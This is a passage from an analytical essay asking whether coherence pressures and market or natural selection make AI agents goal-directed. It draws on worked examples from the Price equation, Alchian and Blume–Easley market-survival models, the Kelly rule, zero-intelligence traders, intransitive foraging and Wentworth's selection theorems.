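dg/dt = a·g(1 − g) − b·g.

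The number *a* is the strength of the pressure. The equation multiplies it by *g* because the pressure can only act on an agent that already has some goals, and by 1 − *g* because an agent that is already consistent has few inconsistencies left to fix. The number *b* stands for anything that reduces goal-directedness, such as the effort of staying consistent.

An agent stops changing when the two terms are equal. This happens at *g* = 0 and where *a*(1 − *g*) = *b*, which gives *g* = 1 − *b*/*a*. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, the second value is 0.6.

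| Starting level | After 5 units of time | After 10 | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent that starts with no goals never acquires any, while one that starts with even very weak goals eventually becomes as goal-directed as the others. None of them reaches 1, and the agent that started at 0.9 becomes less goal-directed. So agents can all be under the same pressure and still end up only partly goal-directed, and only if they had some goals to begin with.

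This version assumes that the pressure takes hold as soon as an agent has any goals. Grace also considered the possibility that it stays weak until an agent is already highly goal-directed. Replacing *g* with *g*² in the first term makes the pressure weaker at low levels:

dg/dt = a·g²(1 − g) − b·g.

If *a* is still 0.5 and *b* is 0.08, agents that start above 0.2 move towards 0.8, but agents that start below 0.2 lose the goals they have. Under the first equation, the same numbers would move all of them towards 0.84. Whether weak goals tend to grow into strong ones can therefore depend on how the pressure varies along the scale.

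The pressure may also change as the agent responds to it. A commenter under Grace's post, romeostevensit, pointed out that becoming coherent sounds like it takes a lot of resources, so an agent may prefer an easier trick that stops one particular money pump. The agent with circular tastes in fruit could refuse to make more than two swaps a day with the same trader. Its preferences would still be circular, but it would have much less reason to repair them. In the first equation, if *b* stays at 0.2 and a trick like this halves *a* to 0.25, the level at which agents settle falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If *a* falls to 0.2 or below, they drift back towards having no goals.

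Tricks like this work best in a narrow environment. If each kind of trader requires its own trick, and a full repair takes as much effort as twenty tricks, an agent will do better with tricks if it meets three kinds of trader but better with the repair if it meets fifty. But a trick can be quite general. Thornley's rule is a single policy that protects an agent from every money pump that exploits gaps in its preferences, and the agent can adopt it without changing any of those preferences.

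## How a population changes when its members do not

An agent that starts with no goals has no preferences to make coherent, so pressure toward coherence does not change it. But a population that contains such agents can still become more goal-directed if they disappear or if agents with goals multiply.

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober illustrated the difference in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a room full of children who can all read well. Perhaps each child learned to read, or perhaps someone tested the children at the door and let in only those who could already read. The test would explain why there are no poor readers in the room, but no child learned to read by taking it. Without the test, every child now in the room would still be able to read, but the room would also include some children who can't.

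AI developers both change individual models and select among them. A company changes a model if it keeps training it until the model pursues outcomes more consistently, and selects among models if it trains twenty and releases the most successful one. Reinforcement learning is closer to changing a model when the same network goes through the whole process and comes out with different settings, although people often say that it "selects for" some behaviour. The training has kept some of the network's habits and removed others.

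The statement "intelligent agents become goal-directed" can be true of a population even if no individual agent changes. If companies stop using the agents without goals, the remaining agents all have goals, but none of them became goal-directed.

### Whether selection explains why one agent has goals

Sober concluded that natural selection can explain why a trait spreads through a population but not why any particular individual has it. Witteveen (2019) defends this view in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* with the example of Rose, who strongly prefers partners with blue eyes. Her preference explains why all her partners have had blue eyes, but not why Thom, her current partner, has them, since he would have had them whatever she liked. Thom has blue eyes because of what he inherited and how he developed.

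The philosopher Karen Neander disagreed, because natural selection is cumulative. When selection spreads one useful change, it makes the next one more likely to arise. Suppose an agent with strong goals appears only through a copying error that occurs about once in a thousand copies of agents with weak goals. If people make ten copies, the chance of getting at least one agent with strong goals is about 1 per cent. If selection makes weak goals so common that people make a thousand copies, the chance is about 63 per cent. Selection is then part of the reason any agent has strong goals.

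Someone on Sober's side can accept all of this and reply that it explains why the population contains an agent with strong goals, but not why this particular agent has strong goals rather than weak ones. Neander's position requires that the same individual would have had different parents under different selection. Many philosophers think that no organism could have had parents other than its own, a view called origin essentialism. Witteveen argues that besides rejecting this view, Neander's side would have to say which other parents an individual could have had, and show that different selection would have caused it to be born to them.

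It is even less clear what makes a piece of software the same individual. Suppose a company had built its assistant from a different base model but kept the name. We could say either that the same assistant would have had different goals or that a different assistant would have taken its place, and the choice makes no difference to what either program would do.

Bence Nanay tried to avoid the question of identity. Suppose resources are limited, and an animal's mother survived to breed only because her brother, who lacked some trait, died. Nanay argued that the brother's death helps explain why the animal has the trait. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, replied that this doesn't address Sober's question, which was why an individual has its traits when *the same individual* could have had different ones. As Witteveen points out, if the mother had died young, the animal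 would never have existed, so it wouldn't have been an animal without the trait. Similarly, if a company had abandoned the model it later copied to make an assistant, there would have been no assistant, rather than one without goals.

A case from Tim Lewens is more useful for thinking about AI. He imagined a trait that develops normally only if a certain proportion of the animals nearby have it, and supposed that selection maintains that proportion. Changing the selection would then change how an individual develops.

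Something similar could happen to the agent with circular preferences among fruits. When a trader exploited it once a year, a one-dollar repair to its preferences took more than 33 years to pay for itself. If selection filled the market with traders who quickly notice circular preferences, and one of them exploited the agent every week, the repair would pay for itself in about eight months. The agent would then have a much better reason to make the repair, even though only the other agents had changed.

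Brian McLoone thinks cases like Lewens's refute Sober's claim as people usually state it. Witteveen answers that in these cases development still explains why the individual has the trait, though selection plays a part in the explanation. On either view, how quickly agents change can depend on which other agents are present, so a researcher can't always study selection and development separately.

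### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that divides any change in a population's average into a part that comes from selection and a part that comes from change in its members:

change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Here *z* is an agent's score for the trait we are following, in this case goal-directedness, from 0 to 1. Its fitness, *w*, is the number of successors it has in the next round, counting the agent itself if it is still running, and *w̄* is the average fitness. Δ*z* is the change from the agent's score to the average score of its successors. E means the average over all agents in the original population. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and score, which is the average of *w* × *z* minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. The covariance is positive when agents with higher scores tend to have more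 successors.

The equation takes a few steps to prove. Each agent contributes *w* successors with an average score of *z* + Δ*z*, so the new mean is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*))/*w̄*. This is the sum of E(*wz*)/*w̄* and E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*. Subtracting the old mean from the first term leaves the covariance of *w* and *z* divided by *w̄*.

Suppose that half the agents in a population have no goals, 40 per cent have weak goals and 10 per cent have strong goals, and that agents with goals have more successors.

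| Goals | Score | Fitness | Share at the start | Share after selection | Share if a quarter of the weak also turn strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 50% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Weak | 0.3 | 1.1 | 40% | 41.1% | 30.8% |
| Strong | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10% | 12.1% | 22.4% |
| Mean score | | | 0.210 | 0.233 | 0.294 |

Average fitness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 1.3, or 1.07. The average of *w* × *z* is 0.249, so the covariance is 0.249 − 1.07 × 0.21, or 0.0243. Dividing by 1.07 gives a rise of 0.023 in the mean score, from 0.210 to 0.233. Every agent has the same score as its predecessor, so the rise comes entirely from the change in proportions.

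Now suppose that a quarter of the successors of weakly goal-directed agents also acquire strong goals. Each of these successors gains 0.6, so the average gain among all successors of weak agents is 0.15. The change within agents therefore adds 0.4 × 1.1 × 0.15 ÷ 1.07, or 0.062, to the mean, which reaches 0.294. Nearly three quarters of the total rise comes from agents that changed, and the rest comes from the new proportions.

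The equation is true of any population by arithmetic alone, so it can't explain why agents with higher scores had more successors. Sober made a related point with a toy that sorts balls by size as they fall through layers of holes. The smallest balls are green, so the green balls end up at the bottom, although the toy doesn't sort by colour. Similarly, goal-directed agents could spread because customers want larger models and these agents happen to run on them.

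The covariance can also be positive by luck. Suppose one agent in a population of ten has goals, and a developer picks five of the ten at random and makes two copies of each to form the next population. The agent with goals has an even chance of being picked, and if it is, the share of agents with goals doubles to 20 per cent. Biologists call such chance changes drift. They are largest in small populations, so a researcher who followed only a few families of AI models could easily mistake drift for an advantage of having goals.

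The equation also assumes that every agent in the new population has a predecessor in the old one. If developers build ten strongly goal-directed agents from scratch and add them to a hundred agents with the starting proportions above, the mean rises from 0.210 to 0.273, even though none of the original agents has changed or been removed.

### Thirty rounds of reform or selection

Over many rounds, reform and selection lead to very different populations. The next table starts from the same shares and applies each process separately. Under reform alone, all agents have equal fitness, and a quarter of the remaining weak agents become strong in each round. Under selection alone, fitness stays at 1, 1.1 and 1.3, and no agent changes.

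| Rounds | No goals, reform alone | Mean score, reform alone | No goals, selection alone | Mean score, selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.210 | 50% | 0.210 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.270 | 47% | 0.233 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.393 | 33% | 0.348 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.436 | 17% | 0.532 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.449 | 2% | 0.807 |
| 30 | 50% | 0.450 | 0.2% | 0.883 |

Reform raises the mean faster at first, but it has no effect on the agents without goals, so the mean can't exceed 0.45, its value if all the weak agents became strong. Selection starts more slowly but continues until almost every agent has strong goals. Either process could raise the mean to between 0.3 and 0.4, but the share of agents without goals would show which one was responsible, because it falls only under selection.

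Selection can only spread traits that some agents already have, so if the population had started with no strongly goal-directed agents, selection alone could never have raised the mean above 0.3, the score of the weak ones. Reform can produce strong agents, which selection then spreads. When both processes operate from the start, only about 10 per cent of the agents lack goals after ten rounds, and the mean is about 0.80.

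Goalless agents can also become a smaller share of the population without becoming fewer. In this example they have a fitness of 1, so each one always has exactly one successor. If the population starts with 100 agents, it has almost 27,000 after thirty rounds of selection, and 50 of them still have no goals. If there were only room for 100 agents, nearly all of the goalless ones would have disappeared by then. Anyone asking whether AI systems without goals will still be available therefore needs to know their number as well as their share.

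These results assume that goal-directed agents keep the same advantage for thirty rounds. Whether they have any advantage depends on the environment.

In Grace's mix of agents, a pressure that works on only some of them can therefore still transform the whole mix if it also affects how many successors they have. Nearly all *surviving* agents could then have goals, even though half of the original agents were never under any pressure to change.

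### When the average rises and half the agents fall

Price's equation separates selection from change within agents. But it averages the changes within agents, which hides the distinction Grace drew between agents generally becoming more goal-directed and only their average goal-directedness rising.

Suppose ten agents each score 0.5, and each has one successor. If five gain 0.4 and the other five lose 0.2, the mean rises by 0.1, just as it would if every agent gained 0.1. All agents have equal fitness, so in both cases the equation attributes the whole 0.1 rise to change within agents.

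The two cases differ for someone who owns one of these agents. In the mixed case, her agent is as likely to become less goal-directed as more, whereas in the uniform case it is certain to become slightly more goal-directed.

Selection can also make haphazard change look like steady improvement. Suppose a developer discards the five agents that fell to 0.3 and replaces them with a copy of each of the five that rose to 0.9, so that all ten agents now score 0.9. An observer who saw only the original ten and the final ten might conclude that some process reliably adds 0.4 to an agent's goal-directedness. She would need records of the discarded agents to learn that the process lowered the score of half the agents it acted on.

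Grace hypothesizes that reform usually makes an agent more goal-directed. Even if this were false, and reform made agents less goal-directed about as often as more, the population could still become highly goal-directed if developers kept the more goal-directed agents. But that would depend on what developers chose to keep, and they might prefer different agents.

### Force or statistical summary

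Grace's title refers to "a force for goal-directed behavior", and in her discussion with Shah she described "a force pulling less goal directed things into being more goal directed". Since the early 2000s, philosophers of biology have argued about whether natural selection is a force.

Sober compared evolutionary theory to Newton's mechanics, treating selection, mutation and migration as forces that each push a population in some direction and together produce the change biologists observe. Mohan Matthen, André Ariew and Denis Walsh defend the opposing view, that selection is a statistical summary of what happens to individuals. Their paper *Four Pillars* credits Darwin with seeing that events such as births, deaths and reproduction are together enough to explain how well organisms fit their surroundings. It also notes that some supporters of the force view count both selection and drift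 as forces, while others count only selection.

In the worked example, selection raised the mean by 0.023. Suppose this happened because customers renewed contracts for goal-directed agents more often. Each renewal had its own causes, such as a manager who liked the results. On the statistical view, those were the only causes, and 0.023 summarises their effect on the mean. Someone who sees selection as a force can reply that the differences in fitness were also a cause, because the mean would have stayed at 0.210 if all three types had been equally fit.

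Both sides can accept the same figures. Deulofeu (2023) describes the dispute as rather metaphysical, because the two sides disagree about the level at which causes operate. Pence (2021) says in *The Causal Structure of Natural Selection* that the dispute combines several independent questions, including how to define fitness and drift and what counts as an evolutionary explanation. Lawrence Shapiro and Sober took their opponents to be arguing that selection has no effects of its own, but *Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Epiphenomenalism* replies that the statistical view of explanation doesn't require this claim.

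Claims about AI don't depend on the answer, because neither side thinks that selection pushes each individual towards the trait it favours. Sober's force acts on the make-up of a population, and he himself denied that selection explains an individual's traits. Similarly, gas released in one corner of a room spreads out as reliably as if something were pushing it, but no force directs any particular molecule towards the empty side.

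"Force" therefore means different things for the routes by which Grace thinks coherence could matter. An agent changes if it or its makers repair its preferences, but more coherent rivals can drive it out of the market without changing it. These routes may well have similar effects on the population's average coherence, but only repair implies that any one agent becomes more coherent.

Suppose a hospital buys a question-answering program with no goals and runs it unchanged for ten rounds. Over those rounds, selection alone raises the market's mean score from 0.210 to 0.532, and the chance that a randomly picked program has at least weak goals rises from 50 to 83 per cent. The hospital therefore has reason to check the next program it buys, although the one it already owns still has a score of 0.

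## Which agents survive in markets and in natural selection

The example of the market that supplied the hospital assumed that goal-directed programs had more successors in every round. Economists and biologists have built models in which agents, mostly firms, traders and animals, gain such an advantage only through their behavior. They use these models to work out which agents keep their wealth or leave descendants.

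### Profit without aiming at profit

Economists usually assume that a firm maximises its profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that a firm can't do this when the future is uncertain, because each choice leads to a range of possible profits and no range is "the maximum". He started with firms that have no motives or foresight. In his model, firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever led them to act as they did.

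In Armen Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them far-sighted. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there can move again, so the traffic shifts to that road although no traveller has changed her route.

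Long survival is weak evidence of skill for the same reason. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses her lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if their heirs continued the game, about a dozen would remain after a thousand years. So we can infer little from a firm's having lasted a century unless we know how many firms started with it and what risks they took.

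Like Sober's reading test, selection by profit can change the set of firms without changing any one of them. In another of Alchian's examples, wages rise and every owner says she won't change her workforce. If higher costs close some of the firms with the most workers per machine, the average number of workers per machine still falls among the remaining firms, as if their owners had responded to the higher wages.

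The survivors also don't have to be very good. Alchian compared the market to a race, which somebody wins even if all the runners loaf. Surviving firms will look like profit maximisers only if some firms happened to act that way. He argued that a firm doesn't need a purpose to succeed, though he didn't deny that real firms have purposes, and he expected them to imitate successful rivals and learn by trial and error.

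Aiming at profit can shorten a firm's life. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a model by the economists Dutta and Radner in which a firm maximises the expected value of the dividends it pays over time. This policy limits how much money stays in the firm, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. If the chance of such a run were 1 per cent a year, 37 per cent of these firms would last a century, but only about one in 23,000 would last a thousand years. Some other policies give a firm a chance of surviving indefinitely. If new firms are varied enough, nearly all old firms will eventually be ones that did not maximise profit.

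Prices also change as money moves from one firm to another, so a firm that was profitable at the old prices may not be at the new ones. In a model from 2002, Blume and Easley found that inefficient firms can therefore drive out efficient ones, and that the market may never settle down. They took this to support an objection by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who argued that if selection is the reason for believing that firms maximise profit, economists should model the selection itself.

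### A bet that ruins a coherent gambler

Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds, round after round, on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. If she stakes a fifth of her money on heads in each round, a win multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. Over many rounds she wins about 60 per cent of the time, so her wealth typically grows each round by a factor of

1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 ≈ 1.02,

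or about 2 per cent. No other fixed fraction makes it grow faster in the long run. Gamblers call this the Kelly rule.

A second gambler maximises her expected wealth. Every dollar she stakes returns $1.20 on average, so she stakes everything in every round. She will still have money after ten rounds only if the coin lands heads ten times in a row, which has a probability of 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent.

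| Rule, starting with $100 | Wealth after six heads and four tails | Average wealth after ten rounds | Chance of having any money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake a fifth | $122 | $148 | 100% |
| Stake everything | $0 | $619 | 0.6% |

The gambler who stakes everything will almost certainly go broke, even though she is coherent. She maximises expected utility and values each dollar equally, so she has strong goals in Grace's sense.

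Her average is still higher, because a few enormous fortunes raise it. If a thousand gamblers with separate coins all stake everything each round, about six of them will have money after ten rounds, with $102,400 each. As a group they will typically be richer than a thousand who stake a fifth of their money each round. But after twenty rounds there is a 96 per cent chance that all of them will be broke.

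The economists DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued that people who trade on worthless information in financial markets can do well as a group even if each is likely to fail, because a lucky few grow rich fast enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, replied that this can happen only if the group is infinite. In a finite group, if each member's share of the wealth eventually shrinks to nothing, the group's share does too.

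One gambler might stake a fifth of her money to maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth. Another might have copied the rule from a book, and a third might be a program whose only instruction is to bet 20 per cent. All three will have the same wealth after the same tosses, so selection by wealth can't favour one over another. Blume and Easley compare this to natural selection, which works on the characteristics an organism displays and not on the genetic information behind them.

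The problem is harder in a market than in betting on a coin because the traders' own bets set the odds. Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that wealth still flows to the rule under which a trader's share of all wealth grows fastest. If only one trader follows the best possible rule of this kind, she eventually owns everything. Traders in their population could follow any rule for saving and investing, whether or not a rational person could have chosen it, and some traders with rational rules lost everything to traders with irrational ones.

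### Which maximisers keep their wealth

Other models have been used to study which traders last when all of them maximise expected utility but some have badly mistaken beliefs. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that if traders care equally about the future and choose how much to save, those who make accurate predictions drive out those who don't. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found the same in a wide class of economies with complete markets, where people can bet on anything that might happen.

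Suppose one of two events, A or B, occurs each day, and traders can buy tickets on either that pay $1 if it occurs. Each trader spends a fixed share of her wealth on consumption and divides the rest between the two tickets according to how likely she thinks each event is. If A occurs, a trader who gave it a probability of 0.6 gains on one who gave it 0.5 by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. If B occurs, she falls behind by a factor of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. When A happens 60 per cent of the time, she pulls ahead by about 2 per cent a day, the same rate as the gambler who stakes a fifth, because betting at even odds on a 60 per cent coin amounts to betting against a market that prices the coin as fair.

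Patience matters too, because traders who consume less have more to invest. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q).

Here β is the trader's discount factor, the weight she gives to tomorrow's satisfaction compared with today's. The sum is over the possible events, where *p* is the true probability of each event and *q* is the probability she gives it. It is zero if her beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market ends up with nothing.

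| Trader | Discount factor | Probability given to A (true value 0.6) | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.6 | −0.051 |
| Inaccurate | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.071 |
| Inaccurate but patient | 0.98 | 0.5 | −0.040 |

If only the first two traders are in the market, the accurate one eventually owns everything. If the third joins them, she outlasts both, although her beliefs are no more accurate than the second trader's.

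The index leaves out the traders' attitudes to risk, even though the gambler who staked everything was ruined. These models rule out that kind of ruin by assuming that the value of a little more consumption grows without limit as a trader's consumption approaches zero, so she never risks having nothing in a situation she thinks possible. A gambler who values every dollar equally doesn't satisfy this assumption.

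Selection can also favor the most accurate traders while making the market price less accurate. In the ticket example, the price of a ticket on A is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Suppose A's true probability is 0.6, and two equally rich and equally patient traders believe it is 0.5 and 0.7. The price is then 60 cents, which is exactly right. But by Blume and Easley's measure, 0.5 is slightly closer to the truth than 0.7, so the trader who believes 0.5 eventually owns everything and the price moves to 50 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* raises this as a general problem, because a market that keeps only the most accurate trader loses the benefit of opposite errors cancelling out. The paper avoids the problem by assuming that some traders base part of their beliefs on the market's consensus.

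Accurate traders can also lose if nobody can bet against the people who are wrong. In one example from Blume and Easley, a trader correctly expects an asset to double his money each period, while an optimist expects it to triple hers. She saves more because she expects a higher return, and the market offers no contract that would let them bet on who is right. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from 50 per cent at the first date to 40 per cent at the second and 2.5 per cent at the tenth. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that accurate beliefs don't guarantee survival. In economies whose total resources grow or shrink fast enough, survival depends on the shape of a trader's utility function as well as on patience and accuracy.

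These results don't show whether agents with goals outlast agents without them, because every trader in these models had strong goals from the start. A study by the economist Scott Condie, which Blume and Easley summarise, comes a little closer. He mixed expected utility maximisers with traders who hold several estimates of each probability and judge an investment by the worst of them. If the economy's total resources never vary, these cautious traders can survive alongside maximisers with correct beliefs, because they avoid risk. If total resources do vary, someone has to carry the risk and earns a return for it. The cautious traders then disappear, provided that the truth lies well inside their range of estimates.

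### Competition that protects incoherent agents

Competition might put incoherent agents at a disadvantage, as Grace suggested when she listed coherent rivals among the things that could make coherence matter. But it can also reduce an incoherent agent's losses. The trader who collected a cent for every swap of fruit had no competitors. If another trader had offered the same swaps for half a cent, the agent would have lost half as much on each one, and enough competition would have brought the fee down to the cost of arranging a swap.

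Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a result of this kind for consumers whose tastes change over time. Suppose that on Monday a woman wants to save $100 until Friday, and pays a bank $5 to lock it away. On Wednesday she wants to spend it, and pays another $5 to release it. She now has $90, but would have kept all $100 if she had done nothing. A bank with no rivals could charge these fees even if locking and releasing money cost it nothing. Competing banks would bid the fees down to zero, so she would still have her $100 on Wednesday after changing her mind.

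In a competitive market everyone trades at the same prices, so each trade exchanges things of equal market value. No series of trades can leave a consumer with less of one thing and no more of anything else, because her holdings would then be worth less than what she started with. Laibson and Yariv's result holds for every consumer in such a market, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. It requires that the value to her of consumption at one time doesn't depend on consumption at other times, though *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives a different condition that also protects her.

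The protection is weaker when trading is costly. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004), an earlier version of the paper, found that people could then plausibly make a series of trades that loses them money, but only if they misjudge their own future behaviour. If releasing the $100 costs the bank a dollar, a woman who knows she will want the money on Wednesday has no reason to lock it away on Monday. A woman who wrongly expects to hold out until Friday will lock it away, then pay the dollar to get it back on Wednesday.

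This kind of competition removes one of the pressures that coherence arguments rely on. Consumers with changing tastes lose nothing to traders, so they have less reason to reform and their rivals gain no advantage over them. Laibson and Yariv point out that the absence of such losses doesn't show whether consumers have standard preferences. Agents could therefore trade for years without being exploited and still be incoherent.

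### An efficient market of random traders

A market can work well even when its traders have no stable aims. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers in a double auction, where both buyers and sellers can announce prices. Ladley, in a review of such models, says that Gode and Sunder compared the programs with business students in the same sort of market.

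Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the total gain from trade as a share of the largest possible gain. When they prevented the programs from buying above their valuation or selling below their cost, efficiency rose to nearly 100 per cent. They concluded that the high efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction and doesn't depend on the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

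An example shows why a budget rule helps so much. Suppose three buyers value an item at $10, $8 and $4, and three sellers have costs of $2, $5 and $9. The best trades match the $10 buyer with the $2 seller and the $8 buyer with the $5 seller, for a total gain of $11. Without the rule, the $4 buyer might buy from the $9 seller, which destroys $5 of value. The rule prevents any trade that would reduce the total, because it requires the price to lie between the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation.

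Some trades can still prevent better ones. If the $4 buyer trades with the $2 seller and the $10 buyer with the $5 seller, the total gain is only $7. But the $10 buyer can bid randomly up to $10, so she will usually outbid someone who can't go above $4.

One objection is that the rule builds in some of the rationality that the experiment seems to do without. According to *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, the programs don't maximise utility but do behave in ways that improve it. This seems right, since a program that never accepts a losing trade already favours some outcomes over others, and an auction itself doesn't stop a person from paying more than an item is worth to her. On Grace's scale the programs might count as having very weak goals, but certainly not strong ones.

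Nothing in the experiment selects among the programs, and each one is as random at the end as at the beginning. The result describes the market as a whole, and someone who saw only the totals might infer that the traders were shrewd, though none were. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, writes that some market outcomes are robust to how intelligent the traders are, while others are sensitive to it.

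### Optimisers that can't drive out their rivals

Biologists often model selection with replicator dynamics, in which a type's share of the population grows when it does better than average and shrinks when it does worse. Norman shows that traders' shares of consumption in a market follow the same dynamics under certain assumptions, including logarithmic utility.

*On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) uses these dynamics to compare agents that inherit a fixed strategy with agents that inherit a rule of picking the best response to what the population did in the last period. Agents with this rule are optimisers in a fairly ordinary sense, but they don't necessarily drive out agents that inherit a dominated strategy.

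Suppose a town has two main roads, each of which takes 20 minutes when empty and 60 minutes when every driver uses it, with the time rising steadily in between. A back road always takes 45 minutes. A driver who tosses a coin to choose between the main roads takes at most 40 minutes on average, so always using the back road is a dominated strategy. Optimisers all take whichever main road was emptier yesterday. If every driver is an optimiser, they all jam the same road each day and take 60 minutes.

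Drivers who use the back road do better than that, so they multiply and the main roads get faster. When 62.5 per cent of drivers are optimisers and 37.5 per cent use the back road, the two types do equally well and neither displaces the other.

If some drivers inherited the habit of tossing a coin, they would always beat the back-road drivers, who would disappear. This agrees with the paper's finding that poor strategies are harder to sustain when agents can inherit randomised ones. So whether a dominated strategy survives depends on which alternatives are in the population, as Alchian said of inefficient firms.

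### Circular choices that maximise survival

The biologists Houston, McNamara and Steer argued in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007) that natural selection need not eliminate circular preferences, even though an animal that keeps exchanging one food for another wastes time and energy. In their account, an animal's best choice can depend on the options it turns down, because those options may still be available later as insurance against bad luck.

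An invented case shows how this can happen. An animal has two days to collect five units of food, or it will starve. Each day it can visit one of two patches, and the same two patches will be available on both days. There are three kinds of patch:

- Patch A yields two units nine times out of ten and three units otherwise.
- Patch B yields three units 80 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise.
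- Patch C yields five units 30 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise.

The table gives the animal's chance of survival if it starts with each patch and then makes the best choice on the second day.

| Patches available | Start with the one named first | Start with the other | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 82% | 80% | A |
| B and C | 70% | 51% | B |
| C and A | 51% | 37% | C |

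The animal chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. An observer who recorded only its first choices would call its preferences circular, but any other pattern of choices would lower its chance of survival. For example, when the choice is between B and C, starting with B works well because if the animal fails on the first day, it still has a 30 per cent chance of finding five units on the second.

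The animal's choices no longer look circular if the observer describes the options fully. "A today with B available tomorrow" is a different prospect from "A today with C available tomorrow", and the animal always picks the prospect with the better chance of survival. Its choices are therefore coherent about survival, even though they are circular about food. Nobody could drain its energy by offering the patches in turn, because its choices would change once the patches stopped being available on both days. Selection in this model favours whichever policy keeps the most animals alive, so it eliminates circular choices only where they reduce survival.

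### Whether the survivors want what selection rewards

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya treated preferences as inherited traits. In their model, individuals meet in pairs to play a game. Each acts on its own preferences, but its evolutionary success depends on the game's actual payoffs, which it may not care about.

Suppose that two animals have three offspring each if both cooperate and one each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it has none and the other has four. Suppose also that some animals like to cooperate, but only with others that share this taste. If animals can recognise each other's preferences, these cooperators have three offspring when they meet each other and one when they meet a selfish animal. Selfish animals always have one, so the taste for cooperation spreads. If animals can't recognise each other's preferences, a selfish animal that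 meets a willing cooperator has four offspring and the cooperator has none, so selfishness spreads.

Dekel and colleagues prove general versions of both results. When players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. When preferences are hidden, each player in a stable outcome must be doing as well as possible given what the other does. These results constrain how a surviving population behaves, but not what its members want. For example, an animal that simply enjoys refusing to cooperate has as many offspring in this game as one that works out how to have the most.

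The philosopher Samir Okasha thinks biologists are entitled to treat an organism as an agent with a goal only if it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits contribute to a single overall goal such as surviving and reproducing. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), he distinguishes this practice from treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses designs.

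Selection doesn't always produce this unity. Most genes have an even chance of passing to each offspring, so they spread only if the animal that carries them reproduces well. But some genes end up in far more than half of a male's sperm. Suppose such a gene passes to 90 per cent of a male's offspring but reduces their number by 30 per cent. It then reaches 63 per cent as many offspring as he would otherwise have had (0.9 × 0.7), while an ordinary gene would reach 50 per cent. The gene can therefore spread even though the animals that carry it have fewer young. Some of the animal's traits then promote its reproduction while others reduce it, and no single goal accounts for them all.

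## What success at a range of tasks requires of an agent

We can learn something about how an agent behaves from its survival in a market or in nature, but little about what it wants. Another approach is to start with an agent that does well at many tasks and work out what it must have inside it. If no agent could do well without some feature, people who choose agents by their results will get agents with that feature, however they build them.

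John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposed a research programme to find selection theorems, which are results about the features agents will have if some process selects them for success in a broad class of environments. Wentworth wanted to know what form an agent's goals and beliefs take, what their inputs and outputs are, and which parts of a physical system they correspond to. An expected utility maximiser, for example, represents its beliefs as probabilities and its goals as a utility function. Its inputs are observations and its outputs are choices between bets.

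In one simple selection theorem, wealth goes to gamblers who stake the share of their money set by the Kelly rule. The theorem predicts who will end up rich but gives no reason why anyone ought to bet that way.

### When selection removes a dominated strategy

Wentworth counted the coherence theorems as selection theorems too, but he acknowledged that proving one strategy dominates another doesn't show that selection will remove the worse one. Selection removes it only if the better strategy is available, the selection process can find it, and the theorem's assumptions fit what the process rewards.

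The drivers who always took the back road followed a dominated strategy, but they kept their share of the population because nobody inherited the habit of tossing a coin. A process can also miss a better strategy that is available. Suppose an agent scores 5, and its developer adjusts one setting at a time, keeping a change only if it raises the score. Changing either of two settings alone lowers the score to 4, but changing both would raise it to 8. The developer will reject each change and never reach 8.

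The assumptions behind coherence arguments may not fit real agents. In discussing the proposal with Wentworth, Shah pointed out that many of these arguments assume an agent has no internal states, but people certainly have them. Someone who chooses soup over cake before dinner and cake over soup afterwards isn't wasting anything, because her hunger has changed. Wentworth added that agents trained to play games often have internal states too.

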